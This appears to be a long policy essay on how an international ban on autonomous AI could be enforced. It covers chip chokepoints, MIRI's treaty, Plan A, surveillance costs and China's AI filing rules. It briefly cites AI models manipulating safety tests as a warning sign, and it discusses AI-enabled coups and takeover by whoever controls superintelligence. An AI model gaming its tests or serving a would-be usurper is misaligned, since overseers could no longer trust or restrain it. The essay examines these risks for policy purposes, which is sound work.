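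The argument does not support a broader ban either. The agent that Chinese hackers used in 2025 was useful because it mostly did what they wanted. A government terrified of superintelligence could still keep thousands of such agents in its security services, and a ban on autonomous AI in general would tempt it to do so secretly.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, agrees with Dodge and Hochberg that China is behind, but concludes that it needs arms control now because it is vulnerable to pre-emptive American action. Soviet leaders, by contrast, were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. Ferguson's account explains why China might sign sincerely. But a frightened government also has a motive to keep a secret programme as insurance, and its reason to support the treaty would weaken as it caught up.

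### Wagman's pact without trust

Wagman does not expect fear alone to make anyone comply. In her proposal, governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or unusual jumps in the use of computing power. If these signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. She considers perfect verification impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that governments do better by complying. This is the condition *pF* > *b* again, with a government as the offender, where *F* is now what other countries can do to it and *p* is the chance that they find out.

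In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) proposes an enforcement system modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and whose risk group she once chaired. Expert panels would assess states and companies. Those that met the criteria would gain trust and access to markets, while the rest would face rising costs. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential, but wants a broader coalition such as the G20 to apply the pressure.

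The financial model is better suited to domestic enforcement than to making states themselves comply. The task force mostly assesses whether governments police their banks, which many governments want to do anyway. It has had much less success when the government is the offender. North Korea has been on its blacklist for years and still steals and launders money to pay for weapons. Wagman rejects the comparison with nuclear arms because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure, whereas states developed nuclear weapons. But Dodge and Hochberg expect a secret state programme.

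Most of her warning signs would also be invisible from outside. Foreigners might notice a surge in electricity use, but they could not see a model manipulating its tests in a military laboratory unless someone told them. If the prize is lasting military superiority, *b* is enormous, and other countries can impose *F* only while they are still strong enough to do so. Sanctions would come too late once a government controlled a superintelligence, so outsiders would have to discover the programme while it was still acquiring chips and drawing power.

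## The case for policing chips and companies instead of citizens

Chips and electricity use are hard to hide, so tracking them could help governments enforce a ban at home and help outsiders catch a state that cheats. Most draft bans would use tracking for both purposes. They would have governments police the hardware and the few firms that own it, and leave ordinary people's computers and messages alone. As long as this works, an authoritarian state gains little from being free to search people's homes, because enforcing the ban doesn't require it.

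### Where the supply chain narrows

A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain with so few firms or sites that regulating them controls everything downstream. The AI chip supply chain has several. The shares below are approximate.

| Stage | Who dominates it | Legal lever |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon | ASML (Netherlands) is the only commercial maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced factories use | Export licences |
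| Advanced factories | TSMC (Taiwan) makes around 90% of the most advanced chips; Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC are the main others | Registration, inspectors on site, production records |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it | Export licences, sales records |
| Chip designers | Nvidia accounts for well over half of the world's AI computing power; Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei design much of the rest | Customer checks, reports of sales |
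| Cloud firms | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 60% of the general cloud market | Customer checks, reports of large training runs |
| Data centres | Thousands of sites, but far fewer that could train an advanced model | Licences, inspections, electricity records |

Democracies already use all of these controls. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify regulators about general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspecting businesses raises fewer constitutional problems than searching homes. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), for example, the Supreme Court let federal agents inspect a licensed gun dealer's storeroom without a warrant, partly because people who enter such a closely regulated trade know they will be inspected.

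There are also technical reasons to regulate computing power. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), officials can measure it, and only a few companies have much of it. Inspectors can, or soon will be able to, check how much a site has, roughly where it is and how the owner divides it between training models and running them.

The first three stages run mainly through the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. This gives democracies the enforcement advantage, because Beijing's ability to watch its own citizens gives it no authority over ASML. The exception is China's own supply chain, where Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC makes them. The more of its chips China makes itself, the more a ban would depend on foreign inspectors getting into Chinese factories. Even with access, inspectors would have a hard job. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*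 (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviewed ways to detect tampering between a chip's design and its manufacture, and found that no single technique gives enough protection.

### MIRI's limits

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would check that these runs use only methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

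To enforce these limits, governments would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (chips with the combined performance of 16 Nvidia H100s) outside monitored sites. The cap is low enough that a forbidden training run would take years. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but would need five years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴, which a thousand H100s would reach in a month. Lower-precision arithmetic could halve these times.

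Governments would also have to find the chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of tracking only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They also reject voluntary declarations, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of confirming where chips are. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately but would need physical access, while chips that report their own location would need fewer visits but more engineering. Scher and colleagues would begin with on-site inspections, partly because owners could refuse to install the location-reporting software.

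They concede that a country that keeps its chips could leave the treaty and quickly start a large training run. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might give everyone else a decade's warning. They chose to let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends a more permissive scheme called Plan A, which would slow AI down rather than ban it. In the accompanying scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who wrote small parts of Plan A, describes the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into licensed data centres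 that each side can audit. The project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because they sit in enormous buildings with their own power supply, and otherwise by following the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the project, told Lawfare in August that data centres that train models or do research would publish everything they did, while those that serve customers would stay private. Engineers would limit the connections between chips in the private centres to make training there very inefficient. New data centres would also have kill switches that either government could use if the deal collapsed. The equipment for checking compliance would initially cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1% to the price of a new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the podcast of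 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team estimated that a secret government project using undetected chips would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The team sees a 10% chance that such a project would match top human experts undetected by 2040, and a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then. These estimates are judgments, but they suggest that the team worries more about politics than about hidden chips.

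A ban on autonomous AI could use Plan A's enforcement methods without adopting its goals. In the Plan A scenario, companies run vast numbers of AI systems as good as top human experts by the mid-2030s.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

Critics called Plan A an Orwellian dystopia. Alexander answers them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, where he compares its rules with the way American law treats Xanax and Adderall. Factories that make these medicines register with the government and submit to inspections, and so do the pharmacies that buy them. This produces a great deal of paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and hardly anyone thinks the system has created a police state. Chips should be easier, he argues, because fewer and larger firms make them. He expects Plan A to raise chip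 prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computation falls by about 30% a year. It would also move the chip industry from about the middle of the range of American industries to the 95th percentile for regulatory burden. (His own guess was the 75th, but a chip expert and an AI model both gave higher figures.)

The comparison works for factories and large buyers. But pharmacies also enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult, so the system keeps records on millions of individual patients. Chip regulation can avoid keeping records on individuals only while the buyers who matter are data centres. Registration also does little if officials fail to act on what they learn. American drug companies reported their opioid shipments to the Drug Enforcement Administration and still sent out about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006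 and 2012.

Alexander also considers whether someone could train a dangerous model on ordinary phones and laptops. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model (one as capable as the best available) would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander writes that the Chinese government could perhaps enlist that many, but not secretly. The largest training run yet spread across distant sites reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips.

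This is reassuring about Plan A, but less so about MIRI's much lower ceiling. If a frontier run takes 10²⁷ FLOP, MIRI's ceiling is 0.1% of frontier scale, about what that decentralised run achieved. The estimated share of the world's consumer devices needed also shrinks by a factor of a thousand, to between 0.005 and 0.01%. If people own eight billion phones and computers, that is 400,000 to 800,000 devices. Coordinating so many over home internet connections would be extremely difficult, but the number needed is no longer prohibitive in itself.

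Under Plan A, nobody would need a licence for a laptop. If production of consumer devices were on track to double from its present level, governments would cap it with tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. He acknowledges that the cap would reduce freedom, since it would work like a tax on buyers.

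### What American chip rules already require

Alexander claims that in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly adopted controls that already go a substantial part of the way towards those in Plan A. He lists bank-style identity checks on chipmakers' customers and on those customers' own customers, promises about model weights, physical security standards, and tests by an outside laboratory.

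The rule contains measures of this kind but applies them much more narrowly than his list suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips. The bureau, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, used to presume that it would refuse licences for these exports, but under the rule it decides case by case. A licence requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers and an independent laboratory to test the product in the United States, according to the bureau's announcement. PolicyRisk, a regulatory information site, adds that exporters must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and verify physical security and limits on the transfer of model weights.

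The rule helps Alexander's case by showing that officials consider such checks practical. But it is poor evidence that Americans have accepted them at home, because an American company that buys H200s for a data centre in Texas does not face the rule's conditions.

In May the bureau issued guidance that a firm anywhere in the world needs a licence for the most advanced chips if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. The requirement dated from 2023, but Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have been obtaining Nvidia's best chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A ban would raise the same problem everywhere, because officials would have to know who ultimately controls each large buyer.

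AI chips have reached China despite these rules for years. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese firms also obtained chips without smuggling. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, describes chips that manufacturers made directly for these firms, sometimes in breach of American rules, and others that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek bought legally because the restrictions came too late.

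At these numbers MIRI's scheme would be hard to enforce, since a thousand stray H100s are enough for a forbidden run. Smuggled chips also have false sales records, so investigators would have to find them through electricity use or informants. But export controls are harder to enforce than a ban would be if China cooperated, because China has no reason to help enforce them. Under a ban, it would have promised to look for the same chips, and if it kept that promise, far fewer would go missing. If it exempted itself, its officials would know where many of the missing chips were and have a strong reason not to say.

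### Chips are not uranium

People who favour chip controls often compare them to the tracking of uranium, which governments have done for decades. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by a specialist who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, explains why the comparison is misleading. In large quantities, uranium is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check that a power station produces only electricity without monitoring the people who use it. AI chips are general-purpose, and their owners use them for many kinds of legitimate work. The writer spent months looking for a technical way to stop only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

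This argument is stronger against monitoring use than against limiting training. An inspector can count chips without learning what they compute. A large training run is also distinctive, because thousands of chips exchange data continuously for weeks. Slower connections between the chips make such a run impractical, whatever the owner wants to train. The essay accepts some export controls and customer checks as justifiable, but objects to severe control over the world's computing power.

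The writer also fears what governments would do with that control, particularly while democracy is weakening in many countries. A government that licenses chips could deny computing power to a hostile newspaper or a rival's donors without spying on anyone. Kokotajlo answered in the Lawfare interview that all training would be public, so outsiders would notice if regulators punished one company and spared another for the same thing. That would help where courts and newspapers are free to use the information, but a company punished unfairly in China would have much less recourse.

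### What inspectors could see

Plan A would do much more than count chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that it would put nearly all AI use in data centres where governments could read the traffic through optical taps. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect most of the economy to depend on AI by then, so the taps could expose business plans, product designs and political campaign strategies.

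The plan provides for "zero data retention", which means that the company running the model keeps no record of a customer's requests, but the critic points out that this would cover very little computing power. Worldwide, the plan allows up to 100,000 H100-equivalents with this guarantee, up to 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version, and up to 100 billion with none. If every category were full, about a millionth of the computing power would have the full guarantee, and about 0.1% would have either version. This is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's assurance to Lawfare that customers' conversations would be no more exposed than they are today.

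One of the plan's authors replied to the critic that the plan would still work reasonably well if it allowed much more private computing and dropped its ban on new open-weight models. Another commenter doubted that much would change, since the US government can in theory already read what people type into models on commercial servers. But today the government has to go through a company, which can demand a legal basis, refuse or sue, and direct access would let it bypass the company.

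The weakness matters especially for authoritarian members. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop a country from secretly training dangerous AI, because other countries would suffer if it did, but no comparable way to make a country respect its own citizens' privacy. One reader asked why China would agree to Plan A when it could have the same plan without the privacy rules. The US government might well drop the rules too, but Americans could challenge that in court and vote against it.

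MIRI's scheme should expose less, because inspectors would mainly need to know whether chips were training a new model or running an old one, and they might be able to tell without reading anybody's conversations. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually reduce the number of inspections needed.

### Cheaper training and published models

The supply chain will not stay narrow enough forever. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, in five years sixteen H100s could do in about a week what would take them five years today. Governments would have to lower the limits to keep pace, and the limits would then apply to universities, small companies and eventually hobbyists. Alexander concedes in *Introducing Plan A* that once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, countries that distrust each other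 can no longer make a verifiable deal. He thinks that stopping the trend altogether might take measures that look authoritarian, so Plan A is meant to finish within a decade or two.

MIRI's scheme would restrict AI research, whereas Plan A would make companies publish theirs so that nobody has a secret lead. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that open publication would probably lead someone to a learning method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for leaking advances. Kokotajlo answered that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if political support appeared.

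How urgent this is depends on whether algorithms can improve without large experiments. Another participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, chip controls would slow the algorithms as well, and the threefold trend would not continue under a ban. But this is one commenter's estimate, and a single discovery could matter more than the average. Scher and colleagues cite a finding that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

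Open-weight models are a more immediate problem. Plan A would stop companies from training new ones after 2030, but nobody would search private computers for old ones. Alexander considers the ban a real loss of freedom, though he suspects companies may stop giving models away anyway, since the newest open-weight models already cost more than $100 million to train. Under the plan, companies would publish their methods instead, so firms in several countries could build comparable models. He worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without making companies share their methods.

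The critic of Plan A argues that open-weight models matter even if few people run their own. A medium-sized company can keep one on its own servers, and others can rent access from firms that specialise in privacy. As with encryption, widespread use also protects the people who need it most, because using it does not mark them as suspicious. But open-weight models also make a ban harder to enforce, because those already released cannot be recalled and chip controls would not reveal what people did with their copies.

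### Agents that run on permitted models

A ban on autonomous AI would have to stop people from running permitted models as agents, and limits on training do little to prevent that. A data centre with slow connections between its chips is bad for training but good for running agents, because an agent mostly uses an existing model many times in a row.

Governments could still act through the companies that host the models. A host can see how often an account calls a model, which tools the model uses and whether the model has been working for hours without human input. Regulators could require hosts to limit unattended sessions, have a person approve purchases and messages, and close the accounts of customers who evade the rules. They could then audit a few dozen hosts rather than millions of users. But an accounting firm that sends ten thousand invoices through a model overnight may produce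 much the same pattern as an agent. Someone would have to read the content to tell them apart, and the privacy objection would then apply in full.

Some AI companies already monitor users' conversations. Alexander recounts that OpenAI banned the account of a user who described gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. They decided against it, and months later the user killed eight people in Canada. Alexander argues that chatbot users have much less privacy than critics of Plan A assume. The case also shows that a company can monitor users closely and still misjudge what it finds.

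Policing chips and companies would cover data centres and firms nearly completely for as long as dangerous training needs a lot of hardware. It would cover research that requires large experiments, but not ideas that people work out on paper or test on a few chips. It could prevent most new open-weight releases, since few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but it could not recall models already released. It would cover agents on commercial servers, though this would reduce privacy somewhat, but not agents on people's own machines.

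An authoritarian government's additional powers would be most useful for policing home computers and the models already on them. MIRI's treaty does not require anyone to monitor home computers, so a surveillance state would have little advantage there in meeting its obligations. A literal ban on autonomous AI would require such monitoring, and the more capable the models people have already downloaded when the ban begins, the more this difference between the treaty and the ban would matter.

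## The case that an unrestricted AI race helps autocracies more

Critics usually compare a ban on autonomous AI with life today, but some supporters reply that life today won't last. Without a ban, they argue, companies and governments would keep racing towards superintelligence, and the winner might become more powerful than any government in history. If so, even a ban that gave the police too much power could leave people freer than the race would.

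### MIRI's concession

Scher and colleagues at MIRI admit that their draft agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", because a government could abuse its control of AI infrastructure and its monitoring of training runs. They suggest defining these powers narrowly, sharing control between countries and making the authorities' work public. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

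Scher and colleagues consider the present course worse because they expect a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, to build superintelligence with very little public oversight. If the system did what its makers wanted, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world and might be able to make their rule permanent. Scher and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at this number.

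This argument is in tension with MIRI's main one, that developers are not on track to make superintelligence do what anyone wants. Nobody could become a dictator by using a system they can't control. The danger of tyranny should therefore matter most to people who are more optimistic than MIRI about controlling AI.

### What winning would do to a democracy

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address people who want the United States to build superintelligence first to protect liberal democracy from China. They grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments act rationally to survive. But a system that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat anyone in America who tried to restrain the people running it. If Congress passed a law against them or a court ordered them to stop, the police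 and soldiers who had to enforce it would be hopelessly outmatched. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill of one company, project leader or security agency.

Engineers might be able to build an AI system that refuses unconstitutional orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a race would leave time for this, because each side would work fast and in secret. They also doubt that any institution could restrain so much power. If none could, the best outcome would be an enlightened despot.

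All this depends on the first assumption. If AI spread gradually through many economies, as electricity did, other countries could keep up and no small group would gain a decisive advantage at home. But countries would also have much less reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China should both prefer restraint, as long as each can trust the other. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other will too.

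The model gives both countries the same payoffs, which is doubtful. Racing is unattractive partly because it damages a country's own political system, and a dictator may not regard more power at home as damage. If racing alone were worth 9 to the dictator instead of 2, the dictator would prefer restraint only if the chance that the other side would also hold back exceeded 1 in 2. A dictator would still have reason to worry that a general or the head of the laboratory might seize the system. But one who felt sure of controlling it personally would lose much less from a race than American voters would.

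### Rulers who no longer need people

Even dictators depend on other people to carry out their orders. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because KGB special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted the decree down within hours. Officers later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. One refusal isn't always enough. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government sent other units.

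Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how advanced AI could free military and government leaders from the restraint of needing human supporters. They could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. A single person might then be able to stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders to obey, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all make the same decision, and the plotters could test the model beforehand.

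Rulers also need people to work and pay taxes. In 1980, striking shipyard workers forced Poland's communist government to recognise an independent trade union, Solidarity. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that replacing human workers with AI would greatly reduce most people's economic and political power. A government that drew most of its revenue from data centres would have little to fear from a strike.

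Existing autocracies might gain more from obedient military AI than democracies would. Many dictators divide their security forces and promote loyal officers over competent ones, which makes a coup less likely but the army worse at fighting. With machines that reliably obeyed them, they would not have to weaken the army to prevent a coup. But a dictator would have to trust the engineers who trained the machines, and one who bought them from abroad would also have to trust the seller. That would favour China, which has its own AI industry, over most other autocracies.

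A ban on autonomous AI would address this danger quite directly, but only if governments obeyed it. Domestic enforcement does nothing to stop the people who command the soldiers, and they have the strongest motive to replace those soldiers with machines. A ruler who secretly exempted the army would have loyal machines while citizens and law-abiding countries had none.

### Is Plan A's surveillance worse than the alternatives?

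The AI Futures Project makes the same comparison in defence of Plan A, its scheme for slowing AI down by putting chips in monitored data centres. Replying to the critic in *AI 2040* who had called the plan's surveillance alarming, one of its authors argued that surveillance would be even worse under Plans B, C and D, which the project likes less. (Plan D is roughly an unrestricted race.) Fewer companies and countries would have the best AI, and the public would know less about how they trained and regulated it. The author thought only Plan S, a shutdown, might plausibly be less frightening. This admission helps supporters of a ban, since Plan S is the option closest to one.

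The author conceded that the United States and China could start Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but thought this was equally an argument against the other plans. Another commenter went further, arguing that every plan for spreading power has a similar version that concentrates it, and that the governments and companies in charge would always prefer that version.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that states rather than companies have been responsible for most past horrors. He argued that Plan A would let governments monitor data centres and shut down most training, with too few safeguards against abuse. The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the US government can already see what happens in data centres. The president can also commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or use export controls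 to block a model's release. Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see much of what the US government can see now.

One reader objected that using those powers today uses up a lot of a government's political capital, and that the government might lose in court. A member of the project conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

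Krier's history is sound, but it may be a poor guide to companies that own superintelligence. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines one company winning the race and taking all the world income that now goes to workers. Its government might then gradually merge with it or seize it, or the company might overthrow the government. Ordinary people would have little say in any of these cases. Under Plan A, by contrast, the project expects about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power in 2035.

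### Facial recognition and unrest in China

No government has yet replaced its army with AI, so the evidence on AI and repression comes from simpler tools. In the most careful study, *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether facial recognition helped Chinese officials prevent unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. One city's police force ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

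Local security agencies bought more facial recognition in the three months after an episode of unrest. It was harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which officials cannot control. Weather that usually encouraged unrest had less effect where security agencies had already accumulated more AI. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no such difference, so the result is probably not just due to richer or more modern places being calmer.

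Security agencies that bought more of the technology hired fewer police afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small example of rulers replacing people with machines, although officers still had to make the arrests. The industry benefited too. Two years after a firm won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, it had made about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, many of them for commercial customers. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

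Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end before chatbots became common, so the study does not cover what censors and police can do with language models.

### Newer evidence, and whether regime type matters

Across China as a whole, protests have continued to rise even as digital surveillance has increased, according to the China Dissent Monitor, cited in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). Surveillance does not resolve grievances such as unpaid wages and confiscated land, and the 2022 demonstrations against Covid lockdowns spread across the country despite censorship. This rise doesn't contradict the earlier study, because facial recognition may prevent some protests while worsening grievances cause even more. A national total cannot show how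 many protests there would have been without the cameras.

Carrozza and colleagues think AI may help aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations before it added digital tools. A government without such a network can now buy ready-made parts of a surveillance system.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They expected the features that make repression easier to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern. Moscow's metro introduced facial recognition as a way to pay fares, and by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. In the United States, Flock Safety has licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities.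 Police must record why they search the data, but often give reasons too vague to audit. Israeli analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each target that the Lavender system recommended in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

These cases show that democracies can build dangerous systems, but they do not show that the form of government is irrelevant. The researchers chose only six systems and left the study of features that might prevent abuse for later work. Amsterdam's program for detecting welfare fraud is the only one that officials are known to have scrapped after audits found bias. China's equivalent in Xinjiang helped send Uyghurs to detention camps, and nobody there could challenge it in an independent court.

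### What a ban would leave in place

The best reply to this case for a ban is that today's repression does not need autonomous AI. In Xinjiang, cameras and phone checks collected vast amounts of data, but Sania and colleagues report that the authorities used simple rules, rather than machine learning, to decide whom to detain. Facial recognition would remain legal as tool AI, and MIRI's limits on training are far too high to affect it.

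Automated censorship would probably survive a ban as well. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues describe systems that remove posts in real time with no human involved. These systems are autonomous, but each does one narrow job, like the self-driving cars that Aguirre would permit.

Governments could use existing language models to read what people write cheaply. Suppose a government wants to scan 100 messages a day from each of a billion people, averaging 30 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). That is three trillion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, a plausible price for a small model, the scanning would cost $300,000 a day, or about $110 million a year. MIRI's draft would let governments keep using such models, and its inspectors would look for forbidden training rather than political spying.

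A ban could therefore prevent a new and perhaps permanent kind of dictatorship without helping people who live under existing ones, such as Uyghurs and Russian protesters. Supporters can fairly answer that an unrestricted race would leave the tools these governments already use legal and add more powerful ones.

### What the comparison assumes

How the two futures compare depends mostly on what one expects of AI. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence arrives within some period if nobody bans it, *c* the chance that someone controls it, and *t* the chance that whoever controls it becomes a tyrant. The race then produces a tyranny of this kind with probability

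*s* × *c* × *t*.

With invented values of 50%, 50% and 40%, the risk is 10%. If a ban carried a 5% risk of tyranny through abuse or cheating, it would be the safer choice. But if the chance of superintelligence were only 10%, the race would carry a 2% risk and the ban would be worse for freedom. The risk that nobody controlled the system would be *s* × (1 − *c*), which is 25% in the first example and 5% in the second. Someone who doubts that AI can be controlled should therefore worry less about dictators but may have an even stronger reason to want a ban.

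The danger could also arise without superintelligence. Machines might gradually replace soldiers and officials as the technology became reliable enough for each job. A ban on very large training runs might not stop this, because an army could combine many narrow systems. A broader ban on autonomous AI might stop it if the ban covered the armed forces and other countries could verify compliance.

MIRI's argument depends on governments using the extra time to build institutions that could keep superintelligence under democratic control, which they might not do. Barez and colleagues cite V-Dem's 2024 report, which found that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic. If that trend continued during a long ban, the governments that lifted it could be less democratic than those that signed it.

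## What China's AI filing and licensing rules can enforce

A ban on autonomous AI would have to control what laboratories build. China's AI rules cover much less of that than their reputation suggests, because officials designed them to control what AI tells the public. Since 2022 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has made companies register certain algorithms, and since 2023 companies have needed its consent to offer the public a chatbot. No large democracy demands anything similar, and people who expect China to enforce a ban easily often have these rules in mind, as well as its cameras and censors.

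### How the rules grew

The regulator began with recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops. Its provisions, in force since March 2022, made companies intervene in what their apps recommended, gave users some new rights and protected gig workers scheduled by algorithms (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). They also required companies to file any recommendation algorithm with "public opinion characteristics" or "social mobilization capabilities" in a central register. This requirement attracted little comment until August 2022, when the regulator published the first 30 entries, from Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and others (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). The public part of each entry was usually one page long.

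In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-made media such as deepfakes) extended the register. Providers had to watermark their systems' output and keep out content that misused someone's likeness or harmed the "nation's image". ChatGPT then prompted the most important rules so far, the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any such service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot.

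Later rules added duties without changing this design. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in its metadata. Enforcement became stricter in 2026, mainly because of these labels and new sector-specific rules, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added AI to that law for the first time. They provide for state support for AI research and computing infrastructure and closer monitoring of risks, and they raise the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

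### One chatbot, from application to launch

A Chinese company that wants to offer its own language model as a chatbot has to file twice, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing". It files the algorithm with the central regulator under the older rules, and the generative service with the regulator's provincial office. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* describes the two registers as parallel systems that overlap somewhat. The process is easier for a company that only builds an app on someone else's approved model, because it can register the app with the local office.

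Before it applies, the company assesses its own model and data. The current yardstick is a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks and sets these minimum tests:

| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
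|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse, from a bank of 500 or more | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
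| Questions the model should answer, from a bank of 500 or more | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A company can't pass the last test by training its chatbot to refuse anything political, because the questions the chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The company must also check each source of training data in advance and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

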